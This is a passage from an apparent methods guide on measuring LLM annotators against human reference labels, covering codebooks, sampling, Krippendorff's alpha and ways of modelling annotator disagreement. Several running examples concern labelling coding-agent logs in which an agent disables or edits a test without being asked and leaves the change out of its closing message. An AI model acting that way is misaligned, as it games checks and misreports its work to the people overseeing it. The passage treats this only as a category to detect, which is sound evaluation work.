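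Economists sometimes let the participants in an experiment chat, then code the messages to find out why people behaved as they did. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, recoded the chat from three published experiments twice, once with three research assistants and once with three language models. Both teams received the same instructions. Each model labelled everything five times, and the researchers took the most common answer.

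The models agreed with the assistants slightly more than the original coding did, with an average kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.750 compared with 0.682. The main conclusions of all three papers also held. In one experiment, a player decided whether to trust a partner who could send a message first. The original paper found that pairs did better when the message contained a promise, and this finding was significant with both the assistants' and the models' labels.

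Some of the detailed results did not hold at first. Groups that chat for a while develop their own shorthand, which the human assistants understood but the models systematically misread. When the researchers explained these terms in the prompt, agreement improved in the category where it had been lowest, and all of the original results held. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the published results when they revised the prompt. In a new study nobody knows the right answer, and adjusting a prompt until it gives the expected finding would be a form of hacking. Baranski and colleagues recommend that assistants code part of the data first, so that researchers can see which expressions the models misread. Comparing the two sets of labels does not require knowing how the study should turn out.

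Baranski and colleagues also explain why a finding may not survive even when a model agrees well with human annotators. They assume that the model imitates the annotators, mistakes included, and adds mistakes of its own. Suppose two human teams each give the correct yes-or-no label to 90% of messages and make unrelated errors. They will agree on 82% of messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that copies the first team 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agrees with that team more often than the second team does. But the same calculation shows that the model is right on only 82% of messages, while the second team is right on 90%. The extra errors could weaken a real relationship until it is no longer statistically significant. The assumption will not always hold. In Törnberg's test, where the correct answers were on record, GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts.

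### Newer models and newer reanalyses

None of the models that Baumann and colleagues tested is among the strongest of late 2026. The models also had to answer in at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to reason about a difficult text first. Current models might well do better. But gains from model size were already shrinking in the 2025 results. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the Llama models' error rate by 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models and found that medium-sized and large ones agreed with people about equally well, though they did not repeat the original studies' regressions in their main comparison.

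*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used labels from several models to repeat two published analyses, a political science study and a large randomised trial of a teaching programme. In the trial, every model's scores showed a significant positive effect, but its size varied substantially. A model's correlation with the gold-standard scores did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate. Random assignment may explain why the effect stayed positive. Because chance decides who receives the programme, a model's mistakes can differ between the groups only if the programme changes the texts in a way that affects how the model scores them. Comparisons of political parties lack this protection because parties choose their own words.

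The newest reanalysis, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), found that the choice of model could still change the sign of an estimate, as it did for one in data from a study by Ballard and colleagues. GPT-5.5-mini, given no examples, was among the worst performers. Statistically correcting the estimates with hand-labelled texts brought them within about 0.02 of those from hand labels alone, but the margins of error were wider when there were few hand labels.

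In a second dataset, from a 2025 study by Foy-Sutherland, the choice of model barely mattered because the models made similar mistakes. The generative models all overestimated the effect, which only the comparison with hand labels revealed. A researcher who compared several models without hand labels would have found their agreement reassuring.

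## Building a human reference set and measuring its reliability

To catch mistakes that several models share, a project needs a reference set whose labels it can defend. Content analysts have an established procedure for building one. They define the concept, write a codebook and test it on a pilot sample. Several people then label a new sample independently, and the analysts measure how closely the labels agree. If agreement is too low, they revise the codebook and repeat the labeling on new items.

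### Writing the codebook

Two researchers who are each sure they know what cheating is may still disagree about a coding agent that disables a broken test and tells the user. One counts any disabled test as cheating, while the other objects only if the agent hid it. The codebook has to settle this, and the easiest way is to ask annotators two simpler questions, whether the agent changed a test without being asked and whether its closing message left out the change. The researchers can then decide which combination of answers counts as cheating, and change that decision later without relabelling anything.

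*Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide for communication researchers, suggests a pilot of about 50 randomly chosen texts, labelled by at least two trained people. The researchers go through the disagreements, clarify the definitions that caused them and repeat the pilot until further changes stop helping. Annotators can discuss hard cases freely at this stage. But their agreement on items they have discussed is not evidence that the codebook works, because they may remember what they decided and the codebook will contain rules written for those items. Researchers therefore have to measure reliability on new items and with a codebook that no longer changes. Artstein and Poesio point out that computational linguists often break the second condition by adding rules during labelling.

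Kravets-Meinke and colleagues also have the candidate models label the pilot texts, and revise both the codebook and the prompt where models and people differ. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) notes that models tend to give unstable or conflicting answers when categories are vague, so this step can expose weak definitions. But researchers may gradually redefine the concept to fit what the model can label easily. If a model cannot tell a disabled test from one that the agent rightly updated, dropping the distinction would improve agreement but ruin the dataset. A change to the codebook should make sense to someone who has never seen the model's answers.

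### Choosing the items

A random sample is the natural choice, because its results apply to the whole dataset. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues report recommendations of 100 to 1,250 randomly chosen texts, depending on the difficulty of the task and how unevenly the labels occur. Even 1,250 may be too few if the behaviour is rare. If 2% of agent runs involve cheating, a random sample of 200 contains about four cases, too few to tell whether annotators can recognise cheating.

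ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for a text-analysis program, recommends as a rule of thumb a sample large enough for chance alone to produce five agreements on each label. If two annotators each assigned a label at random to half of all items, they would agree on it for a quarter of them, so 20 items would be enough. A label they each used 8% of the time would require about 780 items, and one they each used 2% of the time would require 12,500.

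Few projects can afford that, so most will have to include extra items from the rare category. They can find these through user complaints, keyword searches or a judge's flags, but if all the rare items come from the judge's flags, the project can't use the reference set to find what the judge misses. The set should also include borderline items, such as a run in which the agent rewrote a test that really was wrong. The project should record each item's chance of selection, so that an item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times in any estimate for the whole dataset. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of sample differently, using a deliberately varied one to train annotators and refine the prompt, and a random one for the final check. That works well unless the label is very rare.

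### Choosing the annotators and keeping them independent

Annotators should be interchangeable, so that another team with the same qualifications and codebook would produce much the same labels. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires them to work without communicating, guided only by the written instructions. Any training must be repeatable. Close colleagues make poor annotators by this standard, because they may agree from knowing what the study is looking for, and another team could not reproduce their labels from the codebook alone.

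The rule allows expert annotators. Judging whether a reply about household cleaners gives away anything dangerous may take a chemist. A project can still follow the rule if it names the qualification and documents the training, so that it could hire other chemists and expect similar labels. Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators, and Artstein and Poesio add that a larger group is less likely to share an odd reading of the instructions.

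Kravets-Meinke and colleagues recommend using an odd number of annotators and choosing the final label by majority vote. They advise against asking annotators to talk until they agree, because people trade concessions and the most senior person tends to win. They also advise against Gilardi and colleagues' practice of keeping only the items on which everyone agreed, because it makes the model look better than it is. The project should keep every annotator's label as well as the majority label, because some disagreement may be informative.

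Annotators must label items before seeing a model's labels, even if correcting suggestions looks quicker than starting from nothing. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's suggestions shifted the labels people gave on subjective tasks. Testing a model against labels influenced by its own suggestions can make it look better than it is. Suppose a model mislabels 20 items out of 100. If annotators label every item correctly without seeing its suggestions, the model scores 80%. If they see its suggestions and accept ten of the mistakes, it scores 90%, and the reference set records those ten errors as correct answers.

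Annotators may also consult a model without telling anyone. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor told Cox that this happened "all the time". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Cox's evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is, but it is reason enough to check labels that a supplier describes as human.

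Annotators who secretly copy a chatbot's answers do particular harm when their labels will be used to decide whether a model can replace people. Suppose two annotators working alone agree with each other on 80% of items, and each agrees with the chatbot on 80%. If each then copies the chatbot on a random 30% of items, their agreement with it rises to 86% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), but their agreement with each other rises only to about 82% (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.8). The chatbot now appears to match the annotators better than they match each other, even though their own judgments haven't changed.

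Copying is hard to detect. One document Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. Wording and punctuation don't help when the annotator only clicks "harmful" or "safe". A project can ask for a short written reason on some items, record how long each item takes, or have people label a subset under supervision.

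Researchers can also plant items whose answers they know. For oversight labels, they might take a log with an accurate closing message, insert a disabled test and leave the message unchanged. Annotators who read only closing messages will miss the change. If the researchers also include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, an annotator who repeats those mistakes deserves a closer look. Planted items would also catch carelessness. Cox spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

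### Calculating alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but it is not very informative when one label is rare. Artstein describes a task in which annotators search a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols for the roughly 1% that report the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 words or symbols and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

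Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two labels that different annotators gave to the same item. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the sample, regardless of item. If annotators never disagree, alpha is 1. If two labels for the same item differ as much, on average, as two labels drawn at random, alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when annotators disagree more than chance would predict.

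With two possible labels, the distance between two annotators' labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Suppose two annotators label two samples of 100 replies each as harmful or safe. In each sample, they agree on 92 replies, and each annotator calls four of the other eight harmful. Harmful replies are rare in one sample and make up about half of the other.

| | Harmful replies rare | Harmful replies common |
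|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 4 | 46 |
| Both say safe | 88 | 46 |
| Disputed | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| "Harmful" labels out of 200 | 16 | 100 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.148 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The observed disagreement is 0.08 in both samples. In the first, 16 of the 200 labels are "harmful" and 184 are "safe", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability

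$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 16 \times 184}{200 \times 199} = 0.148,$$

and alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.148, or about 0.46. In the second, the labels divide evenly, random pairs differ about half the time, and alpha is about 0.84.

The gap reflects how often the annotators agree that a reply is harmful. In the first sample, each annotator labels eight replies harmful, but only four replies get that label from both. In the second, each labels 50 harmful, and 46 get that label from both. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, chance-corrected agreement is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also assigns, which is 50% in the first sample.

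Some disagreements matter more than others. If annotators score harm from 1 to 5, a 1 against a 2 is a smaller difference than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, handles this by changing the distance between labels:

- **Nominal** distance suits categories with no order, such as types of harm. It is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch.
- **Interval** distance suits scores with equal steps. It is the squared difference, so 1 against 2 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16.
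- **Ordinal** distance suits ranks, such as "safe", "borderline" and "harmful", whose steps may not be equal. It depends on how many labels lie between the two ranks in the data.

For ranks $c$ and $k$, where $n_g$ is the number of labels at rank $g$, the ordinal distance is

$$\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2.$$

If annotators used "safe" 9 times, "borderline" 13 times and "harmful" 10 times, then the distance between "safe" and "borderline" is 11², and the distance between "safe" and "harmful" is 22.5². A rank that nobody used adds nothing to the distance.

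The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example of election articles rated on a four-point scale, alpha was 0.76 with ordinal distances and 0.48 with nominal ones, because most disagreements were only one step wide. The right choice depends on how the project will use the labels. A project that collects five-point harm scores but treats everything from 3 up as unsafe should calculate alpha on the resulting safe and unsafe labels. If annotators often disagree about whether an item is a 2 or a 3, alpha could be high on the scores but low on those labels.

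Alpha also depends on the mix of items. If the researchers added 40 clearly harmful replies to the sample with few harmful ones, and both annotators recognised them all, alpha would rise from 0.46 to 0.87, even though the annotators would still disagree on the same items as before. Adding borderline replies would tend to lower it. An alpha from a deliberately varied sample therefore describes only that sample. To estimate reliability on its real data, the project needs the selection weights or a separate random sample.

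### How much agreement is enough

Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.800 for reliable data and 0.667 for data that support only tentative conclusions. The annotators in the second sample pass, while those in the first fall well short of both. Average agreement among the three political scientists in Nakamura and colleagues' study was also below both thresholds, even on the tasks where they agreed most.

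The 0.800 threshold is based on Krippendorff's observation in 1980, reported by Reidsma and Carletta, that correlations between hand-labelled variables tend to lose statistical significance when reliability falls below that level. Krippendorff later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard", and Artstein and Poesio note that the lower boundary was highly tentative from the start. They admit that choosing an adequate level for a given purpose is "little more than a black art". Medical researchers often accept values above 0.4, so a medical journal might accept the first sample.

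Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should ask how far reliability falls short of perfect and whether their analysis can tolerate the gap. Checking only that agreement is better than chance is far too weak a test, because almost any annotators who read the items will pass it. Hayes and Krippendorff also recommend a confidence interval around alpha, because it is estimated from a sample. Their software computes the interval by drawing pairs of labels from the data at random, recalculating alpha, and repeating this thousands of times. For the election articles, the estimate of 0.76 had a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and about a 95% chance of being below 0.80.

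Rare labels make alpha especially uncertain. In the first sample, alpha would have been 0.64 if the annotators had agreed that two of the eight disputed replies were harmful, and 0.24 if they had split on two of the four that they both called harmful. The same changes in the second sample would give 0.88 and 0.80. A project with few harmful items should check the lower end of the interval before deciding that its labels are good enough.

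When alpha is too low, calculating it separately for each label can show which distinction causes the disagreement, and leaving out one annotator at a time can show whether one person reads the codebook differently from the rest. Dropping that person and reporting the higher figure would overstate the codebook's reliability, because the next team may include someone who reads it the same way. The researchers should find out what that person misunderstood, rewrite the instruction and measure reliability again on fresh items. The same thresholds are a doubtful way to decide whether a model can serve as an annotator, so that decision needs a separate test.

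### The dispute over rare labels

Hayes and Krippendorff cite a 1988 comparison of 43 measures of agreement for unordered categories, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints since 2013 about the two most popular measures, alpha and Cohen's kappa. Unlike alpha, kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this can raise kappa when disagreement is one-sided. If one annotator in the first sample called all eight disputed replies harmful and the other called none harmful, kappa would rise slightly, from 0.457 to 0.468, while alpha would stay the same. The difference is usually this small, and a more serious dispute concerns both measures.

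Annotators can agree on nearly everything and still get a score near zero, which critics find absurd. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes an example Krippendorff used in reply. Two doctors give 1,000 people the same test for a rare disease, and each finds one sick person, but not the same one. They agree on 998 cases, yet alpha is −0.0005. Krippendorff considers this fair, because a test that never led the doctors to agree on a sick patient is useless for finding sick patients.

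Gwet replies that this confuses the quality of the test with the agreement between the doctors, which is plainly high. Alpha would be just as low if the disease were common and each doctor had called a different patient healthy, even though they would then agree on 998 sick patients. But the doctors still would not have shown that they can tell sick people from healthy ones, since anybody who called nearly everyone sick would agree just as often. Artstein and Poesio argue more generally that when one label dominates, agreement on the rare label is the real test of reliability, whether or not the rare label is the one researchers care about.

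Gwet's own measure, AC1, starts from a different idea of chance. It assumes that annotators agree by luck only on items where they are guessing, and that lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. For two labels, with $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $\pi$ for the share of all labels that are "harmful",

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{A_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

AC1 uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$ as its expected agreement, while alpha uses almost exactly the same quantity as its expected *disagreement*, so the two measures move in opposite directions as a label becomes rare. The two doctors get an AC1 of 0.998. AC1 is 0.84 in the sample where harmful replies are common, the same as alpha, and 0.91 in the sample where they are rare. It is therefore higher for the annotators who agree on half of the harmful replies than for those who agree on 92% of them.

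That is a poor result for most harm and oversight labels, because the rare category is the reason for collecting them. Still, the critics are right that most labels can be correct even when alpha is low. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion would both choose the common label for about 90% of items, and would usually be right. Researchers who only need safe replies could use the 88 that both annotators called safe in the first sample, but those studying harmful replies could not trust the "harmful" labels. Reporting alpha together with the agreement on each label (here 50% for "harmful" and 96% for "safe") lets readers judge whether the data suit their purpose.

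### Disagreement with a pattern

Reidsma and Carletta raise a different objection, that no threshold can show whether labels are fit for training a model. They tested this in a simulation with 3,000 items, each with a known correct label from a set of five. They changed some labels to imitate human mistakes, producing 200 versions of the data with reliability from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, comparing its output with the altered labels, as a real project would have to, and also with the correct ones.

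When the mistakes were random, the network was more accurate than its test score suggested. It had learned to ignore much of the noise, so some of its correct answers were scored as wrong because they didn't match the altered test labels. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) also argues from simulations that agreement between annotators does not limit how well a model trained on their labels can perform.

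When the imitation annotators overused one label, the test score could instead be misleadingly high, because the network learned to overuse that label too and its matching answers were marked correct. This happened only when kappa fell below about 0.55 if the items' features predicted the correct labels very strongly, but it could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the features predicted them weakly. Similarly, a reward model could pass a test by favouring long answers if the annotators who favoured them in its training data also labelled its test set.

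Artstein and Poesio accept the result but not the conclusion that reliability is unimportant for training data. A learning system may find a pattern in almost any set of labels, so researchers need some evidence that the pattern corresponds to something real. If annotators cannot agree on which agents cheated, a model that predicts their labels well may have learned nothing about cheating. A low alpha is therefore a reason to examine the concept and the codebook, even when a model could be trained successfully despite the noise.

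Disagreements need checking even when alpha is high, because Krippendorff's threshold assumes that they are random. He advised looking for structure in them. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. The test will detect, for example, that one annotator regularly says "deceptive" where the other says "careless". It does not work with only two labels, such as "harmful" and "safe", because one annotator's label on a disputed item then always determines the other's.

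With two labels per item, researchers can check whether one annotator calls replies harmful more often than the other. If one annotator had called all eight disputed replies harmful, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since eight fair coin flips all match less than 1% of the time. Researchers can also check whether disputed items differ from the rest in length, topic, language or the model that wrote them. If annotators disagree mostly about long replies, a reward model could learn one annotator's preference about length as though it were part of the definition of harm.

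## Deciding whether annotators' disagreement is error or information

A pattern in annotators' disagreements may be a fault to fix or information about people that the dataset should record. Content analysts usually assume it is a fault. They reason that if two trained people label the same reply differently using the same codebook, then someone made a mistake, the training failed, the codebook has a gap, or the concept is too vague to measure.

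Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject this approach for tasks that involve interpretation. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but split over one about the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce and people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it never says so. The split shows how unclear the sentence is, and a majority label would discard that information.

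Aroyo and Welty also argue that increasingly detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. The guidelines for one 2002 dataset told annotators to assume that people's locations don't change. Annotators therefore had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, even though the sentence was about her going elsewhere to escape the chaos there.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. Plank cites a study of people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, in which at least 20% of the data showed plausible variation. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) want model evaluations to account for such variation. But none of these researchers thinks that every unusual label is informative.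 In a keynote talk, Plank (2022) summarised Basile and colleagues' sources of variation: the item, differences between people, and context and attention, which includes slips.

### What a rule says and what people think

People who treat disagreement as error and people who treat it as information are often answering different questions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes asking annotators to apply a rule from asking them what they believe. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy needs annotators to apply that policy, so disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear. A researcher who wants to know which posts people find hateful needs the annotators' own beliefs, and forcing them to agree would erase the differences the researcher wants to measure.

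Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups to label 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and any two of them agreed on 74% of posts on average. The second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed on 94%. The third group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to go by, and agreed on 72.5%. Asking for an objective answer did not raise agreement unless annotators also had detailed guidelines. The 94% agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good or that they changed anyone's mind about the posts.

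Many alignment projects need both kinds of label. Annotators can check the log to see whether a coding agent edited a test, and apply the developers' rule to decide whether that edit counts as cheating. Whether users would find a joke offensive depends on the users' own views. The question "Is this reply harmful?" could be about the company's policy or about public opinion, and if the project doesn't specify which, its annotators will choose for themselves. Röttger and colleagues warn that the resulting dataset neither applies one standard consistently nor measures the range of opinion.

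Experts can mislabel a text by relying on what they already know about its subject. In Aroyo and Welty's study, medical experts labelled a sentence as saying that haemophilia causes a certain joint disease, because they knew that it does. The sentence mentioned only a relationship between the two, and the crowd workers, who read it more literally, didn't mark a cause. Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to agreement, but their examples don't require such a broad conclusion. A sentence can be ambiguous without all facts being matters of opinion. If an agent disabled a test, for example, that is still true even if ten hurried annotators all missed it.

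### Finding the source of a disagreement

Suppose ten people label 200 chatbot replies as harmful or safe, then label the same replies again a month later. They repeat their earlier labels 90% of the time, but any two of them agree only 65% of the time.

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Assume that each person has a settled answer for every reply and occasionally gives the other one by accident. To produce 90% self-agreement, accidents must affect about 5% of labels. If everyone had the same settled answers, two people would also agree 90% of the time. Let $w$ be the agreement of people with themselves, $b$ the agreement between two people, and $s$ the share of replies on which two people's settled answers match. Then

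$$b = sw + (1-s)(1-w), \qquad s = \frac{0.65-0.10}{0.90-0.10} \approx 0.69.$$

Two annotators therefore have different settled answers on about 31% of replies. Even if nobody made careless mistakes, agreement would rise only from 65% to 69%, so telling annotators to concentrate would barely help. If self-agreement had been 70%, most of the disagreement could have come from annotators changing their own answers.

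Annotators giving the same answers a second time doesn't show that the differences between them are worth keeping. Someone who clicks "safe" on everything will be perfectly consistent, and someone who misreads the codebook will probably misread it again next month. People may also remember their earlier answers, which is a reason to wait several weeks and shuffle the replies. The project team still has to work out which of four causes explains the disagreement, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to check.

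**Carelessness** shows up on easy items. A careless annotator may fail planted items, work suspiciously fast, or change labels on replies that nobody else finds difficult. Aroyo and Welty look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other individual worker. They first exclude the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned them, and they report that their measures are more than 90% effective. But the same measures could flag the only deaf annotator on a set of jokes about deafness. A project should therefore check how an outlier did on planted items before removing that person's labels.

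**An unclear codebook** can make annotators disagree because they read the question differently. Their reasons for their labels might show that half of them took "harmful" to mean harmful to the user, while the rest included harm to anyone the user might hurt. If the project wants people's own opinions, the rewritten question should specify whose harm counts but not which replies are harmful. Röttger and colleagues showed experimentally that detailed enough rules can make people agree whatever they believe, so a rise in agreement after adding such rules wouldn't prove that the annotators had misunderstood the question.

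**An ambiguous item** divides people regardless of their general outlook, and the same person may change their label or say that both labels are reasonable. A user who asks "how do I get rid of him?" could want to evict a lodger or be planning a murder. The project team can show annotators the earlier conversation if it exists, or keep the item and record the uncertainty.

**Stable differences between people** remain after the other checks. Each annotator takes the same side on similar replies, including new ones, and can explain why. The project can test this by predicting each person's labels on half of the replies from their labels on the other half. If knowing who the annotator is improves the prediction, the difference is systematic. It might still come from unequal expertise, so annotators' reasons matter as much as the statistics.

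Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a formal version of this analysis. They used a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained each label. Two months later the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and said which were valid. Chew and colleagues modelled the chance that reviewer $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s label on item $j$:

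$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = c + \text{annotator}_i + \text{reviewer}_k + \text{item}_j + \text{pair}_{ik}.$$

The pair term is high if one person accepts another's reasoning more often than the other terms predict. If disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, acceptance should vary most by item. If people hold different but coherent views, acceptance should vary mostly by person and pair.

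The variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for reviewers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one, but the figures seem more mixed. The item variance was about four times the pair variance. The large reviewer variance shows that some people were stricter than others, but they didn't necessarily read the sentences differently. The pairs also include people reviewing their own work, which they may have found more convincing. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

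Another result is better evidence that the variation wasn't carelessness. Annotators disagreed with the consensus more often on ambiguous items than on others, but they were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on those items.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest is to replace the majority label with a soft label, the distribution of people's answers. If six out of ten people call a reply harmful, the soft label is 60% harmful and 40% safe. A model can learn from it by minimising the cross-entropy

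$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives it. The lowest value comes when the model also answers 60% and 40%. Training on the majority label would instead push the model towards 100% harmful, as though nobody had objected.

Soft labels need more annotators than majority labels do. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from ten people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 people has one of about 5. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers to their medical questions settled at about 15 workers per sentence, though they expect the number to vary by subject. Soft labels also preserve mistakes. In the invented project, a reply that everyone privately considered safe would still get about 5% "harmful" labels by accident.

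A soft label also doesn't record which annotator chose which label. Suppose three strict and three lenient annotators each label some of the replies, and two nearly identical jokes go to different groups of three. If two strict annotators see the first joke and only one sees the second, the majority calls the first harmful and the second safe. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, avoids this by training one model to predict each annotator's label separately, and the developer can then combine the predictions. The method matched or beat the usual methods on seven subjective tasks. The spread of its predictions also tracked human disagreement better than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty.

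Crowd workers often label only a few items each, which makes it hard to learn an individual's habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains on the groups instead. This worked better than majority labels or a separate model for every annotator, and required less computing.

Counting every annotator equally can also be the wrong choice. If a joke is about deaf people and one annotator in ten is deaf, the other nine will usually decide the label. *When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore models individual annotators' ratings to predict how members of the group a text targets would judge it. A team that does this is making a value choice about whose judgment counts, and should document that choice. Members of the group may also disagree with each other.

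Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless labels while keeping differences between groups. Their Bayesian model assumes that each group has one correct label for each item, $T_{ik}$ for item $i$ and group $k$. Annotator $j$ gives that label with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise picks from a personal pattern of careless answers, $\xi_j$. The chance that the annotator gives label $a$ is therefore

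$$\theta_j\,[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $a$ is the group's label and 0 if it isn't. The model estimates all the unknowns together. If members of a group keep giving the same unusual answer, it treats the answer as the group's view, and if one person's answers fit no group's pattern, it lowers its estimate of that person's care.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. As the groups diverged, methods that assume one correct label per item recovered the minority's view less accurately, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single truth. This was a favourable test, though, because the simulated annotators behaved just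 as NUTMEG assumes.

Small groups still required many labels per item. In another simulation, a group that made up 30% of annotators needed five labels per item for NUTMEG to recover its view with 92% accuracy. A group that made up 10% needed more than 15, because many items had few or no labels from its members. Recruiting more people from the small group would cost less than collecting more labels from everyone.

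The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's distribution of answers better than those trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw labels. Majority labels often worked better than raw ones, which suggests that keeping every label can keep a lot of noise. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues think that people disagreed about what was offensive, but not along demographic lines. A project should therefore check that its groups explain the disagreement before building a model around them.

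Whichever method a project uses, it has to test the result against something other than majority labels. Plank points out that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation in labels still score their models against a single correct label, which can't show whether the models learned that variation.

### When more than one label is defensible

Even a complete set of soft labels can hide what people think, because most projects make annotators choose one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that requiring a single answer can lead a project to choose the wrong LLM judge.

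Suppose 70 of 100 replies have one defensible label, and the other 30 could reasonably be called either harmful or safe. When forced to choose, people call those 30 safe. Judge A labels the 70 clear replies correctly but calls the other 30 harmful. Judge B mislabels 14 of the clear replies but calls the other 30 safe, as people do. The usual test selects B because it agrees with the human labels on 86 replies and A agrees on only 70, even though 14 of B's labels are wrong and all of A's are defensible.

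The solution is to let people mark every label they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. They compared response sets with forced answers on 11 real rating tasks, using nine commercial models. Judges chosen with forced answers performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The typical gap was smaller, but a project that collects only forced answers can't measure its own.

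Collecting more forced answers won't reveal annotators' response sets, meaning the labels each person finds reasonable. Suppose 60 people think a reply can only be called safe and 40 think it can only be called harmful. For another reply, all 100 people think either label is reasonable, and 60 of them happen to pick "safe". The soft labels are identical, but a filter that blocks whatever at least half of people could reasonably call harmful should allow the first reply, where 40% find that label reasonable, and block the second, where everyone does. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced answers don't determine the response sets unless the options cover every case, for example by including "either".

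Adding that option need not require more ratings. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with the complete list of options selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item from a list without it. Annotators' slips affected the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, because slips tend to lower every judge's score, whereas forced choices favour any judge that resolves doubtful cases as people do. Slips still distorted estimates of how common a label was.

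Some annotators may choose "either" to avoid thinking about an item. A project could detect this by planting items with one clear answer, or by asking annotators for a short reason for each label they mark as reasonable. If the project is applying a rule, frequent "either" answers also show where the rule needs more work.

### Whether a model can reproduce the spread of human answers

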